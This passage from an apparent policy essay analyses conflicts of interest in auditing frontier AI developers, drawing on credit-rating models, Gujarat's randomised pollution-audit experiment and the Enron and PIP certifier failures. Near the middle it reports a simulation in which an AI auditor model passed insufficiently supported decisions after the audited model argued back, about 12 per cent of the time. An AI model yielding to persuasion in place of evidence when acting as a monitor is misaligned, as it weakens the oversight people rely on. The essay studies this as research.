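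A large client can also make an auditor more careful. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, looked for leniency in the local offices of the five largest accounting firms, because a single client matters far more to an office than to the whole firm. The average client accounted for about 8 per cent of an office's audited sales, while each firm's largest client accounted for less than 0.2 per cent of the firm's total. Among 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, auditors were more likely to issue a warning about a company's survival if the company was a relatively large client of the office.

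Their explanation is that a larger client is worth more to an auditor but also exposes it to a larger loss if a lax audit is discovered. They calculated that a lawsuit over a 10 per cent fall in General Motors' market value would have claimed more than any of the five firms earned worldwide in a year. Auditors of AI developers may not face a comparable threat. The FRONTIER Act would shield licensed IVOs from most claims over a catastrophe, which would remove much of the risk that seems to have kept the accountants strict.

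### Shopping for a verdict

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to default, and the borrower usually pays them. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models an agency that privately receives an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad. The agency shows the investment's seller a proposed rating, and the seller pays only if it wants the rating published. Since no seller wants to publish a bad rating, the agency collects its fee only for a good one. The gap between pass and fail is therefore 1, the largest it can be. The agency inflates its ratings whenever the fee exceeds what it expects to lose from damage to its reputation.

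That expected cost can be small. In the model, investors catch a dishonest agency only if the investment defaults. If the agency's signal is right 80 per cent of the time and one bad investment in ten defaults, a false good rating has an 8 per cent chance of being exposed. An agency with $40 million of future profits at stake would then inflate a rating for any fee above $3.2 million. The model even assumes that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied, an assumption described in the paper as "somewhat extreme".

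Published ratings can be inflated even when every agency is honest, if sellers can choose which ratings to publish. The economists Skreta and Veldkamp showed this in 2009 with a model in which every agency gives its unbiased opinion. Agencies nearly agree about a simple investment, so the seller gains little by seeking several ratings. As investments become more complex, honest ratings differ more, and the seller can publish the most favourable.

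The same could happen with a frontier model. If its safeguards are inadequate but each honest auditor has a 20 per cent chance of mistakenly passing them, a developer that consults three auditors whose mistakes are independent has about a 49 per cent chance of getting at least one pass. Investors who understand that sellers can shop for opinions will be suspicious of a missing opinion only if they know the seller asked for it. Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, admitted in 2008 that there was a lot of shopping, and that the market did not know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it.

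When sellers can shop for ratings, a second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives the seller another chance of a good rating. Bolton and colleagues found that, for a wide range of assumptions, investors and sellers together do worse with two agencies than with one. The result depends on enough investors taking ratings at face value. Later studies have measured whether competition lowers standards in practice.

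In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, agreed with the three main rating agencies that sellers would pay for a rating in advance, whatever it turned out to be. In the same model, this ends deliberate inflation, but sellers can still shop for ratings and hide the bad ones unless agencies must also disclose every rating a seller requests. An agency paid in advance also has less reason to invest in accuracy, so Bolton and colleagues suggest that a regulator may need to supervise its methods.

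Illinois and California have adopted something close to the first remedy by forbidding pay that depends on the result. Even with full disclosure, a developer could approach only the auditor it expected to be most lenient, which random assignment would prevent.

### Favours that nobody can prove

The models of ratings mostly concern fees, but a developer can reward an auditor in other ways. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes a factory owner who cannot see which pieces a worker has made badly. The owner hires an engineer to inspect a sample and report the number of faults. If the owner can observe every payment between the worker and the engineer, a flat salary is enough to get honest reports, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. If the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the two do best when the engineer reports few faults and they share the proceeds. In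 the simplest version of the model, the reports become worthless and the owner does better without an engineer.

Few of these rewards involve cash, which would be too easy to trace. Tirole lists contract renewals, favours at work and jobs for former officials. A defence contractor that hires an official who once supervised it can always say it wanted the official's talent. A pool pays the auditor a flat fee, as the owner pays the engineer, so hidden rewards could defeat it in the same way. In the worked example, even if the gap between pass and fail disappeared, any favour worth more than $2 million would make leniency profitable. A favour to an individual tester could cost much less, because the tester would get a well-paid job at the developer while the tester's old employer would bear most of the $40 million loss.

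Long relationships make such bargains easier to keep. The worker knows how many pieces were faulty and can tell whether the engineer covered for them, while the owner can't. Tirole therefore saw some value in moving supervisors between jobs, keeping engagements short and bringing in independent auditors, but warned that someone would have to watch the auditors too. Short engagements also give auditors less time for the learning that DeAngelo's theory describes. In the example above, a new auditor would cost $1 million more each year than an experienced one and would know the client's systems less well.

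Tirole's model has another solution if the owner can eventually observe something that reflects the quality of the work. The owner can then tie the engineer's pay to that outcome, which gives the engineer a reason to be strict with the worker. Making an insurer responsible for verification follows the same logic, because the insurer would pay for some of the harm it failed to prevent.

### When reputation is not enough

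*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) uses a formal model to show that reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if the agency earns enough from work other than rating complex products. Otherwise, it may build up a good name with accurate ratings and later exploit it by selling inflated ones. The paper examined a defence that the agencies gave after the American mortgage market collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Accused of deliberate laxity, they said that they would never put their reputations at risk. An auditor that specialises in frontier AI would have very little other income, so concern for its reputation might not keep it honest.

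A good reputation can give an auditor a reason to stay honest, but it can also make selling an undeserved pass more profitable. An unknown auditor gains little by selling one, because few people will believe it. A trusted auditor's pass is worth much more to a developer with something to hide. If the auditor also expects demand for its work to shrink, perhaps because developers plan to bring testing in-house, it has less future business to lose by selling a pass.

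An auditor can also protect its reputation by avoiding unpopular findings. VoxEU's *Do reputational concerns lead to reliable ratings?* argues that caring about reputation is different from caring about reliability. For example, an auditor may find private evidence that a widely admired model is dangerous. If it reports the danger and no disaster follows, people may conclude that it is alarmist, even if the warning was sound. If it keeps quiet and a disaster follows, it can say that everyone else missed the danger too.

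Mathis and colleagues proposed a "platform-pays" model, in which a central platform would stand between the sellers of investments and the agencies that rate them. The proposal was a forerunner of the verification pool.

### One large customer instead of many small ones

If a pool assigns auditors at random, failing a developer this year doesn't change an auditor's chance of drawing that developer next year. Leniency toward that developer then gains the auditor nothing and still has an expected cost of $2 million, so the auditor is better off being honest.

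However, the auditor now depends on the pool. Suppose all five of its clients, worth $10 million each, join the pool, which then supplies the auditor's entire income of $50 million. The largest developers have seats on the pool's board, which tends to drop strict auditors. If failing one of those developers lowers the auditor's chance of staying in the pool by 0.15, the auditor gains $7.5 million in expected income by being lenient. This is nearly twice the $4 million it gained by being lenient when one developer was paying, even though the drop in its chance of being kept is less than half as large.

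A much smaller bias would make leniency profitable. With a 5 per cent chance of exposure, the gap would only have to exceed 0.04, compared with 0.2 for a single $10 million client. Outsiders would struggle to detect a bias of four percentage points. If the pool normally kept nine auditors in ten each year, establishing such a difference by the usual statistical standards would take well over a thousand decisions, and a pool of ten auditors would make only ten a year.

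Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, treats diversified income as key to an auditor's private incentives for good work. A pool can reduce that diversification by replacing many small sources of income with one large one. An auditor that offends one client can look for another, but an auditor dropped by the only pool may have to close. The danger is greatest if the pool's board can drop auditors at its discretion. Tirole expected organisations worried about collusion to rely on impersonal rules, and a pool could do so by giving auditors fixed terms and removing them only for faults defined in advance.

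The pool could also make leniency riskier. If back-checks raise the chance of exposure to 0.3, the expected cost of leniency rises to $12 million, and honesty is again more profitable than leniency, even with the biased board.

| Arrangement | Gap between pass and fail | Value of the work | Gain from leniency | Chance of exposure | Expected cost of leniency | What pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
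| Developer chooses and pays | 0.4 | $10m | $4m | 0.05 | $2m | Leniency |
| Pool with random assignment and a neutral board | 0 | $50m | $0 | 0.05 | $2m | Honesty |
| Pool whose board drops strict auditors | 0.15 | $50m | $7.5m | 0.05 | $2m | Leniency |
| Same pool with back-checks | 0.15 | $50m | $7.5m | 0.3 | $12m | Honesty |

Back-checks on that scale would be expensive. If a second team recognised an unjustified pass 60 per cent of the time, the pool would have to repeat half of all audits to reach a 0.3 chance of exposure. Repeating a little under a third would just about cancel the gain from leniency. The second team might also punish honest auditors by mistake. If back-checks wrongly condemned them one time in ten, leniency would add only 0.2 to the chance of punishment, and the expected cost of choosing it would fall to $8 million, barely more than the gain.

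The second team also needs to be paid by someone else. If the same board can drop it for contradicting a lenient first auditor, it has much the same incentive to be lenient. An overseer outside the pool could order the back-checks, as the FRONTIER Act would allow the Under Secretary to do for IVOs.

A pool or a government could reward good detection directly, but the form of the reward matters. *Both eyes open* (2023) models private regulators that inspect AI companies and are paid by a government. In the model, paying them only when they catch unsafe behaviour destabilises the market. For example, if every company became safe, the inspectors would lose their income and leave, and companies could then grow careless. Paying inspectors unless they miss unsafe behaviour works better in the model, provided they are good enough at detecting it. The government must still look for misses, because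 it can't withhold payment for those it doesn't discover.

### What the models leave out

These calculations assume that the auditor knows the right verdict and then decides whether to report it. Heavier penalties would do little to deter an auditor whose bias is unconscious, because that auditor sees no wrongdoing to hide. Removing the financial interest might still help, if it is what distorts the auditor's judgement. This is a reason to close the gap between what the auditor gains from a pass and from a fail, rather than rely on punishment alone, but we cannot tell from the models how large the bias is.

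Audit quality depends on competence as well as on who pays. DeAngelo defined it as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a fault and report it. Payment mostly affects reporting. An expert who finds 80 per cent of serious faults and suppresses half of them would still warn the public about 40 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a novice who finds only that many but reports them all. Replacing the compromised expert with the honest novice would therefore leave the public slightly worse off. A pool that picks auditors at random could make that replacement, so it needs to test their skill before admitting them.

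The payer also influences what the auditor measures, whereas the inequality takes that as fixed and covers only whether the auditor reports honestly. *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) compares ratings that investors buy with ratings that companies buy. Investors, who want to trade profitably, pay for as much information as possible about a company's underlying prospects. Companies pay for ratings that also reflect their managers' effort, which gives the managers a stronger reason to work hard. By analogy, an audit that a developer pays for could improve its safety practices even while giving outsiders less information than they want about how dangerous its models are.

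The inequality is hardest to satisfy when the harm is very rare. If only a catastrophe can expose an unjustified pass, and the chance of one is one in a thousand, then deterring a $4 million gain requires a loss of $4 billion. An auditor worth $50 million can lose only that much, however large the fine. Nearly all of the deterrence must therefore come from back-checks, which can expose a misreported test but not a mistaken estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

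## Experiments that changed how auditors are paid and assigned

The most direct test of these predictions was in the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists stopped factories from choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that false reports of pollution within the legal limit fell by about 80 per cent, and that the dirtiest factories then cut their pollution.

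### An audit market that nobody trusted

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The scheme had safeguards against conflicts of interest. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and each of its teams could audit at most 15 plants a year. Teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and the board could remove auditors from its register for inaccurate reports. On paper, these rules were stricter than the new Illinois law.

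The safeguards achieved little. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), and plants that disclosed what they had paid reported an average of about 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently selling reports without taking all the measurements. The board assumed the reports were unreliable and gave them only a cursory look.

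### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions subject to the audit rule. A lottery put 233 of them under a new system for two years, and the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. The fee came from a central pool of money the researchers had raised for the study, not from a levy on industry. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to check a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.

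In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. They compared each auditor's readings for each pollutant with the back-checks and averaged the differences into a single score. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The back-checkers sampled the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same places and with the same methods, typically ten days later. The colleges that did the back-checks audited a different class of plant, so they could not win business from the plants they checked. Because pollution changes from day to day, a single mismatch is weak evidence of misreporting. But honest errors should run in both directions, so if auditors as a group consistently report less pollution than the back-checkers find, some of them are misreporting.

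Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the same college teams to a sample of plants under the old system. They didn't warn the auditors there or pass the results to the board. This gave them an independent check on the audits under both systems.

### Readings just below the limit

The clearest evidence of false reporting came from readings of particulates, the fine dust in chimney gases, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 73 per cent of plants were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, and that only 7 per cent were above it. The back-checks found 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent above the limit.

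The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the back-check readings did not. If the cluster had arisen because plants cleaned up only as much as the law required, the back-checks would have shown it too. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper for an auditor to write down a safe number than to measure and document a very low one.

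The pattern held across the eight pollutants in the main analysis. These approximate figures follow from the paper's estimates:

| | Back-checks | Auditors' reports | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, old system | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
| Readings within the limit, new system | 62% | 67% | 5 points |
| Readings just below the limit, old system | 10% | 37% | 27 points |
| Readings just below the limit, new system | 9% | 18% | 9 points |

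The new system therefore removed most, but not all, of the false reporting. For particulates, its auditors still reported 39 per cent of plants as just below the limit, while back-checks found 14 per cent there.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' research network, J-PAL, reports a 28 per cent fall in air and water pollutants combined. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The size of the effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the effect shrank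 to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were those furthest above it. They had the most to lose from an honest report. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70 per cent of the board's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power. That share was under 10 per cent when pollution was below one and a half times the limit.

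A parallel experiment also suggests that penalties mattered. When the board more than doubled its own inspections of some plants, citations also more than doubled, but costly penalties barely increased, and the fall in pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. These preliminary results appear in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a companion report for 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development policy.

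The companion report puts the extra cost of a proper audit at about $400 per plant per year and the cost of back-checks at about $180. The journal article, which counts more kinds of cost, estimates costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300. The benefits are much less certain than the costs because the researchers had no good estimates of the harm pollution does in urban Gujarat. They valued it at the rates that China and Colombia charge polluters. According to the companion report, the data cannot rule out a net gain of zero.

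### What a bundle of reforms can prove

The experiment made leniency less rewarding and riskier for auditors. Random assignment stopped plants from dropping an auditor for failing them, back-checks made leniency more likely to be exposed, and the higher fee gave auditors more to lose. Because all 233 plants got the whole package, the experiment can't show how much the pool contributed. The sample was too small to test each part separately.

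Duflo and colleagues doubt that the pool would have achieved much on its own. If plants could still pick their auditors, they would choose lenient ones regardless of who paid the fee. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe. They argue that back-checks alone would also be weak, because auditors known for leniency would still win business. This reasoning is persuasive, but the experiment did not test it.

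Because the bonus for accuracy began only in the second year, its effect can be partly separated from that of the other reforms. Auditors under the new system already reported more pollution in the first year, so the other reforms seem to have worked without the bonus. When it began, their reported pollution rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations, while reports under the old system stayed flat. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped. The evidence is weaker than for the main result, because no lottery decided who would receive the bonus, and the estimate assumes that nothing else changed for those auditors at the same time.

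Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, which allows a more informative comparison within firms. A firm's reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit when it worked under the new system. The reform therefore didn't succeed just by attracting more honest firms. The extra income can't explain the change either, since a firm could have spent it on better work at all its plants. When the researchers used back-checks to compare the same firms' accuracy directly, the estimate still favoured the new system but was too imprecise to be conclusive.

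Back-checks may also have had an effect of their own. By the end of the second year, audit firms that had just been back-checked reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those plants too. The paper calls this evidence tentative. It also warns that the results might fade after two years, for example if auditors began to collude with the back-checkers.

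### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the High Court also had to agree, and the reforms took effect only in 2015. According to J-PAL's announcement, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the new guidelines required random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work.

The state adopted the first of these. Software now assigns auditors at random, with no input from the auditors or the regulator's staff. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that officials were reading the reports in their offices and nobody was repeating measurements at the plants. A former official said the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie suspected that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, had been an obstacle.

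The reform also moved away from the experiment's method of payment. The researchers had recommended that the board fix the fee and verify that the auditor received it, without the accuracy bonus. According to J-PAL, plants pay a fixed cost for each audit. A fixed price stops plants from bargaining over the fee, but it is a smaller change than paying auditors from a separate fund.

India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined audit reports on 26 industrial sites from 2017 to 2019. *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG's 2022 audit of air pollution control in Gujarat, says that the auditors' air samples did not match data from the board's inspections and from continuous monitors. Only six of the 26 reports estimated the site's total air emissions, and the board had not asked for the missing figures. The public could not see any of the reports.

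These findings are worrying, but they don't show that auditors became lenient again. CAG did not say whether the auditors' figures were too low or too high, and its sample included power stations and refineries, which are much larger than the plants in the experiment. CAG also found that the state had abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts in 2018, which is a plausible reason for the missing back-checks. Neither CAG nor 3ie measured whether auditors stayed honest without back-checks.

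Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on versions of the scheme, but by 2019 both still relied on plants to certify themselves. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that call for random assignment of registered auditors. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They make an agency responsible for monitoring how auditors perform, but its listed duties do not include repeating any of the auditors' measurements.

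The same rules also allow registered auditors to do audits assigned by a project's own developer. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies may hire these auditors to check their own compliance, and that experts think the scheme's success depends on the auditors' independence. Nearly half of the posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant that year, so few boards could have spared staff for back-checks.

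### How far the design carries over to AI

The back-checks worked in Gujarat because an auditor's main finding was a number that a second visitor could measure again. Tests of AI models partly meet this condition, but judgements of adequacy do not. A factory's smoke changes from week to week, but a developer can store a model unchanged, so a second team could repeat the same hacking test on it. That team would need the same access, model version and settings. Even then, two honest teams could get different results if one was better at drawing out the model's abilities.

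AI auditors would probably do far fewer audits than the firms in the experiment, so back-checks would reveal less about each auditor. Of the 42 audit firms available to the board in the experiment's first year, 18 worked under the new system. They covered the 163 plants that filed reports, so the average firm had about nine plants and made about 27 visits. With one visit in five back-checked, each firm could expect about five checks a year, which is enough to reveal habitual misreporting. If the six companies in the White House accord each had one audit a year, the same rate would produce about one back-check a year for the whole industry. An auditor with a single client would expect one every five years.

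An AI pool could reduce this problem by rechecking a sample of the tests in each audit. If an audit contained 50 tests, an outside team could rerun ten of them every year for every developer. This would catch an auditor that misreported results, but not one that chose easy tests.

Back-checkers would also be hard to find. In Gujarat, engineering colleges had the right equipment and did not want the plants' business. Few teams could repeat a frontier AI audit, and most of them would also want to do the original audits. A government testing body could fill the role if it had enough staff.

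Random assignment would take more time in AI, because an auditor may need months to learn a developer's systems, while a Gujarat auditor could measure a textile plant's pollution in a day. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where auditors need time to learn about a client, but longer relationships carry the risk of collusion that Tirole described.

The improvement would probably be smaller as well. Some auditors under Gujarat's old system invented their readings, which left a lot of room for progress, whereas METR and Apollo do run their tests. If developer-paid AI auditors are mostly honest but slightly too lenient, a similar reform can't be expected to cut false passes by 80 per cent.

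### Bias that an auditor does not notice

Psychologists who study conflicts of interest worry less about auditors who knowingly report false results, such as readings they never took, than about auditors who believe their own lenient verdicts. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this "moral seduction" and use it to explain why professionals are often unaware of how much a conflict of interest has compromised them.

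Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people believe their own biased judgements by comparing what they said publicly with what they judged privately. Participants affiliated with an interested party favoured that party both in public and in private, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. If they had only been pleasing their side, their private judgements should have moved back towards the truth. The researchers concluded that the participants believed their biased assessments.

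Max Bazerman, a co-author of both papers, drew on this research in testimony to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *The Challenge of Auditor Independence* argues that attempts to deter the bias are "doomed to failure" because it is unconscious, and that the structure of audit firms makes independence impossible even for honest people.

Disclosing conflicts may not help either. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), as summarised by Management And Accounting Web, Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued that investors can't correct accurately for a conflict they are told about, and that disclosing it may even make the auditor more biased. This is a reason to doubt that it will help for Illinois to require audit reports to list the conflicts of the people who worked on them.

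The accounting profession is more hopeful. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants requires its members to be free of conflicts of interest and not to subordinate their judgement to others. The institute accepts that auditors are under pressure but maintains that they can be independent enough for people to rely on their work, according to *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article critical of that position. The laboratory results don't refute the institute's view, because a bias can be real but too small to change many verdicts, especially when the auditor works in a team, follows detailed standards and could face a lawsuit.

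The same firms in Gujarat became more truthful when their incentives changed, but this need not contradict Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore. Much of the false reporting was probably deliberate, and deliberate lying responds to incentives. The pollution readings also left little room for self-deception. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore thought that very little ambiguity is enough to bias a judgement, and an AI auditor deciding whether a safeguard is adequate faces a great deal of ambiguity.

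Back-checks cannot settle judgements of adequacy, so for these it may matter more whom the auditor feels it is working for. A pool could help by becoming the auditor's client, but an auditor that spends months in a developer's offices may come to identify with the developer regardless of who pays.

### A simulated audit with language models

A good argument from the audited party can also sway an auditor. The online essay *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a simulation in which one AI model made a decision and a second audited it. The 150 cases involved purchasing, requests for special access, and disclosures in model cards (the documents developers publish about a model's abilities and limits). In every case, the first model had some evidence for its decision but too little to satisfy the stated policy, so a clean pass was never the correct verdict.

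The auditor first gave a private verdict. In most cases, the audited model could then reply before the auditor gave its final verdict. The main measure was how often the auditor objected at first, received no new evidence, and passed the decision anyway, sometimes with caveats. This happened about 12 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 4 per cent when the auditor's instructions included a reminder to stay independent and not to accept polished explanations in place of evidence. In the 25 cases where the audited model could not reply, the auditor never gave a false pass.

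The comparison with those 25 cases is very weak evidence. If the true rate of false passes without a reply were 5 per cent, 25 cases would still include none more than a quarter of the time. The essay does not name the models, and other models might have given a different result. Whoever scored the cases also had to decide what counted as new evidence, and a good argument about old evidence can be a legitimate reason to change one's mind.

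The simulation had no fees, repeat business or competing auditors, so it provides no evidence for or against an industry-funded pool. At most, it suggests that an auditor may be at risk of capture when a client replies to a draft finding. Clients also reply to draft findings in human audits.

The essay proposes that, at that moment, an auditor that has called a claim unsupported should not pass it unless the client supplies the missing evidence, or the auditor drops the requirement and explains why. The essay notes that this rule could be too rigid. A milder version would suit human auditors of AI developers. They could record their first verdict and their reasons for any change, so that a back-checker could see which objections were dropped without new evidence.

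## Case histories of certifiers that failed

In Gujarat, researchers sent a second team to repeat auditors' readings and measured how often the auditors had misreported. Elsewhere, outsiders usually learn that a certificate was wrong only after a disaster, when investigators with legal powers get access to the certifier's files. Inquiries and courts have examined the certifiers involved in the collapse of Enron, the PIP breast implant fraud in France, a factory fire in Pakistan, a dam failure in Brazil and two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

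A certifier may wrongly pass a client because it has been captured, but also because it was careless, because the rules required it to check paperwork when the danger lay in the product, or because the client hid the fault well enough to fool a careful inspector. The case for capture is strongest when the certifier knew of the fault, or had good reason to suspect it, and passed the client anyway. These explanations can overlap, since a certifier that fears losing a client may prefer not to look too hard.

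### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, was Enron's outside auditor and also sold it internal auditing and consulting. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting. These figures come from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), which draws on subpoenaed documents and interviews with 13 past and present Enron directors.

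Enron called the combination an "integrated audit", and most of its directors saw it as an advantage. But it meant that Andersen was auditing deals it had helped design. Andersen earned $5.7 million, on top of its audit fee, for advice on two sets of transactions known as Chewco and LJM. In the LJM transactions, Enron traded with private investment funds run by its own chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, and the funds profited at Enron's expense. Deals of this kind helped Enron keep assets and debts off its books and look healthier than it was.

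Andersen's own partners thought Enron's accounting was risky. The firm put Enron in its highest risk category in 1999 and 2000. David Duncan, who led the audit team, briefed the audit committee of Enron's board in February 1999. He brought a list of accounting practices that Andersen rated as high risk. He had written on it that Andersen was "on board with all of these", but that many pushed limits and others could take a different view.

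Two years later, 14 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, the amounts that Enron kept off its balance sheet, and a way of booking profits that one partner described as "intelligent gambling" in a summary of the meeting. They also estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, according to Fox News (2015). They kept the client on the grounds that Andersen seemed to have the right people and processes to manage the risk. The next month, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from a role overseeing the Enron work at Enron's request.

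At a Senate hearing after Enron collapsed, Senator Susan Collins asked Robert Jaedicke, who had chaired the company's audit committee for more than ten years, whether he had ever known an auditor to admit being too close to management. He said he had not, and added, "They would not last very long if they did that."

In the autumn of 2001, Andersen decided that the method it had recommended for the Raptors, a group of Enron deals, broke accounting rules. The correction cut Enron's shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

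Andersen told Congress that it had made "honest errors", including a mistaken professional judgement about an off-balance-sheet Enron partnership, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen in second Enron probe* (2001). The finance magazine CFO reports that Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, dismissed the idea that large fees had made the firm less vigilant. An inquiry set up by Enron's board concluded that Andersen had failed in its professional duties. An Andersen partner called that inquiry a "self-review" meant to shift the blame from Enron's leadership, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002).

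Andersen's defence has some merit. Auditors use risk ratings to decide how much work a client needs, so a high rating does not prove that the firm knew the accounts were false. Andersen also repeatedly warned the audit committee, which did nothing. But Andersen did not propose any change in Enron's practices at the February 1999 briefing, and it kept approving the published accounts without telling investors about its doubts. This is the best evidence of auditor capture in the five cases, because what the partners told each other can be compared with what the firm told the public.

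The documents support several of the channels of capture described earlier: the hope of keeping a client, the sale of other services, and the client's influence over who does the audit. They cannot show how much the consulting mattered, since the $25 million annual audit fee might have been enough to compromise the auditor on its own.

Exposure then destroyed Andersen. A court convicted the firm on criminal charges over its handling of the Enron audit, and it surrendered its licences in 2002. Rivals bought most of its practices. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, but The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen* notes that the damage to the firm's reputation kept it from coming back. Few auditors have had more to lose, so the partners who kept Enron as a client in February 2001 must have thought that exposure was unlikely or that their judgement was sound.

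### The ban on selling consulting to audit clients

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a public overseer for auditors and called for rules on their independence. *Commission Adopts Rules Strengthening Auditor Independence*, from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how the agency put those rules into effect. An accounting firm may not sell an audit client any of nine services, including bookkeeping. The client's audit committee must approve in advance every other service the company buys from its auditor, and the company must tell investors what it paid. The Act also called for rules on rotating the partners in charge of an audit, according to the SEC's final rule.

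The ban would have given Andersen much less reason to approve deals that its own consultants had been paid to design. But Enron would still have chosen its auditor, and Andersen would still have had $25 million a year to lose. The Illinois law is vaguer because it does not define the financial interests it bans, so it is unclear whether an AI auditor could also sell the developer advice on the safeguards it is about to audit.

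### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) deceived its certifier for more than seven years. To sell breast implants in the European Union, PIP needed approval from a notified body, a private organisation that a member state has designated to assess medical devices. Manufacturers choose and pay their notified body. PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland, which approved PIP's quality system in 1997, renewed the approval three times, and certified the design of its silicone implants in 2004 and 2009.

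From late 2002, PIP filled many of these implants with an unauthorised gel instead of the approved one supplied by Nusil. French health inspectors discovered the switch in March 2010. The gel could cause inflammation and the implants could rupture early, so the health ministry advised women to have them removed. By then, according to FDAnews, more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants.

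PIP's records contained obvious evidence of its fraud. A 2023 ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, summarises the lower court's findings. In 2004 PIP made about 20,000 implants of the certified type but bought no Nusil gel, the approved filling. Its staff deleted purchases of the unauthorised gel from the computer records but did not invent purchases of Nusil. Auditors from TÜV Rheinland's group checked the purchasing department that November. Comparing gel purchases with implant production would have shown that something was wrong.

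PIP also had advance notice of audits, and its employees hid the unauthorised gel only when they heard that one was due. The lower court concluded that an unannounced visit would inevitably have exposed the fraud. Asking Nusil about its deliveries would also have exposed it.

TÜV Rheinland replies in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that PIP supplied false documents on a large scale and that its job was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished implants. The criminal courts accepted that PIP had defrauded TÜV Rheinland, and Medtech Insight's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* reports the final ruling on that point. TÜV Rheinland also told the civil courts that the comparison was harder than it sounds, because auditors would have had to pick out one gel from many raw materials, work out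 how much each type of implant needed, and allow for stocks left from earlier years. It added that up to 2007 PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other makers'.

In 2017 the European Court of Justice issued a ruling that partly supported the certifier. It held that notified bodies have no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if there are signs that a device may not comply, they must do whatever is necessary to find out.

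French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland had seen enough to trigger that duty. A commercial court in Toulon found it liable in 2013, as the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts. Two years later an appeal court cleared it, and Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported that hundreds of women would have to pay back their damages. In 2018 the Cour de cassation overturned that decision. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), the court reasoned that because the auditors had said they checked PIP's records of raw materials, they should have investigated further.

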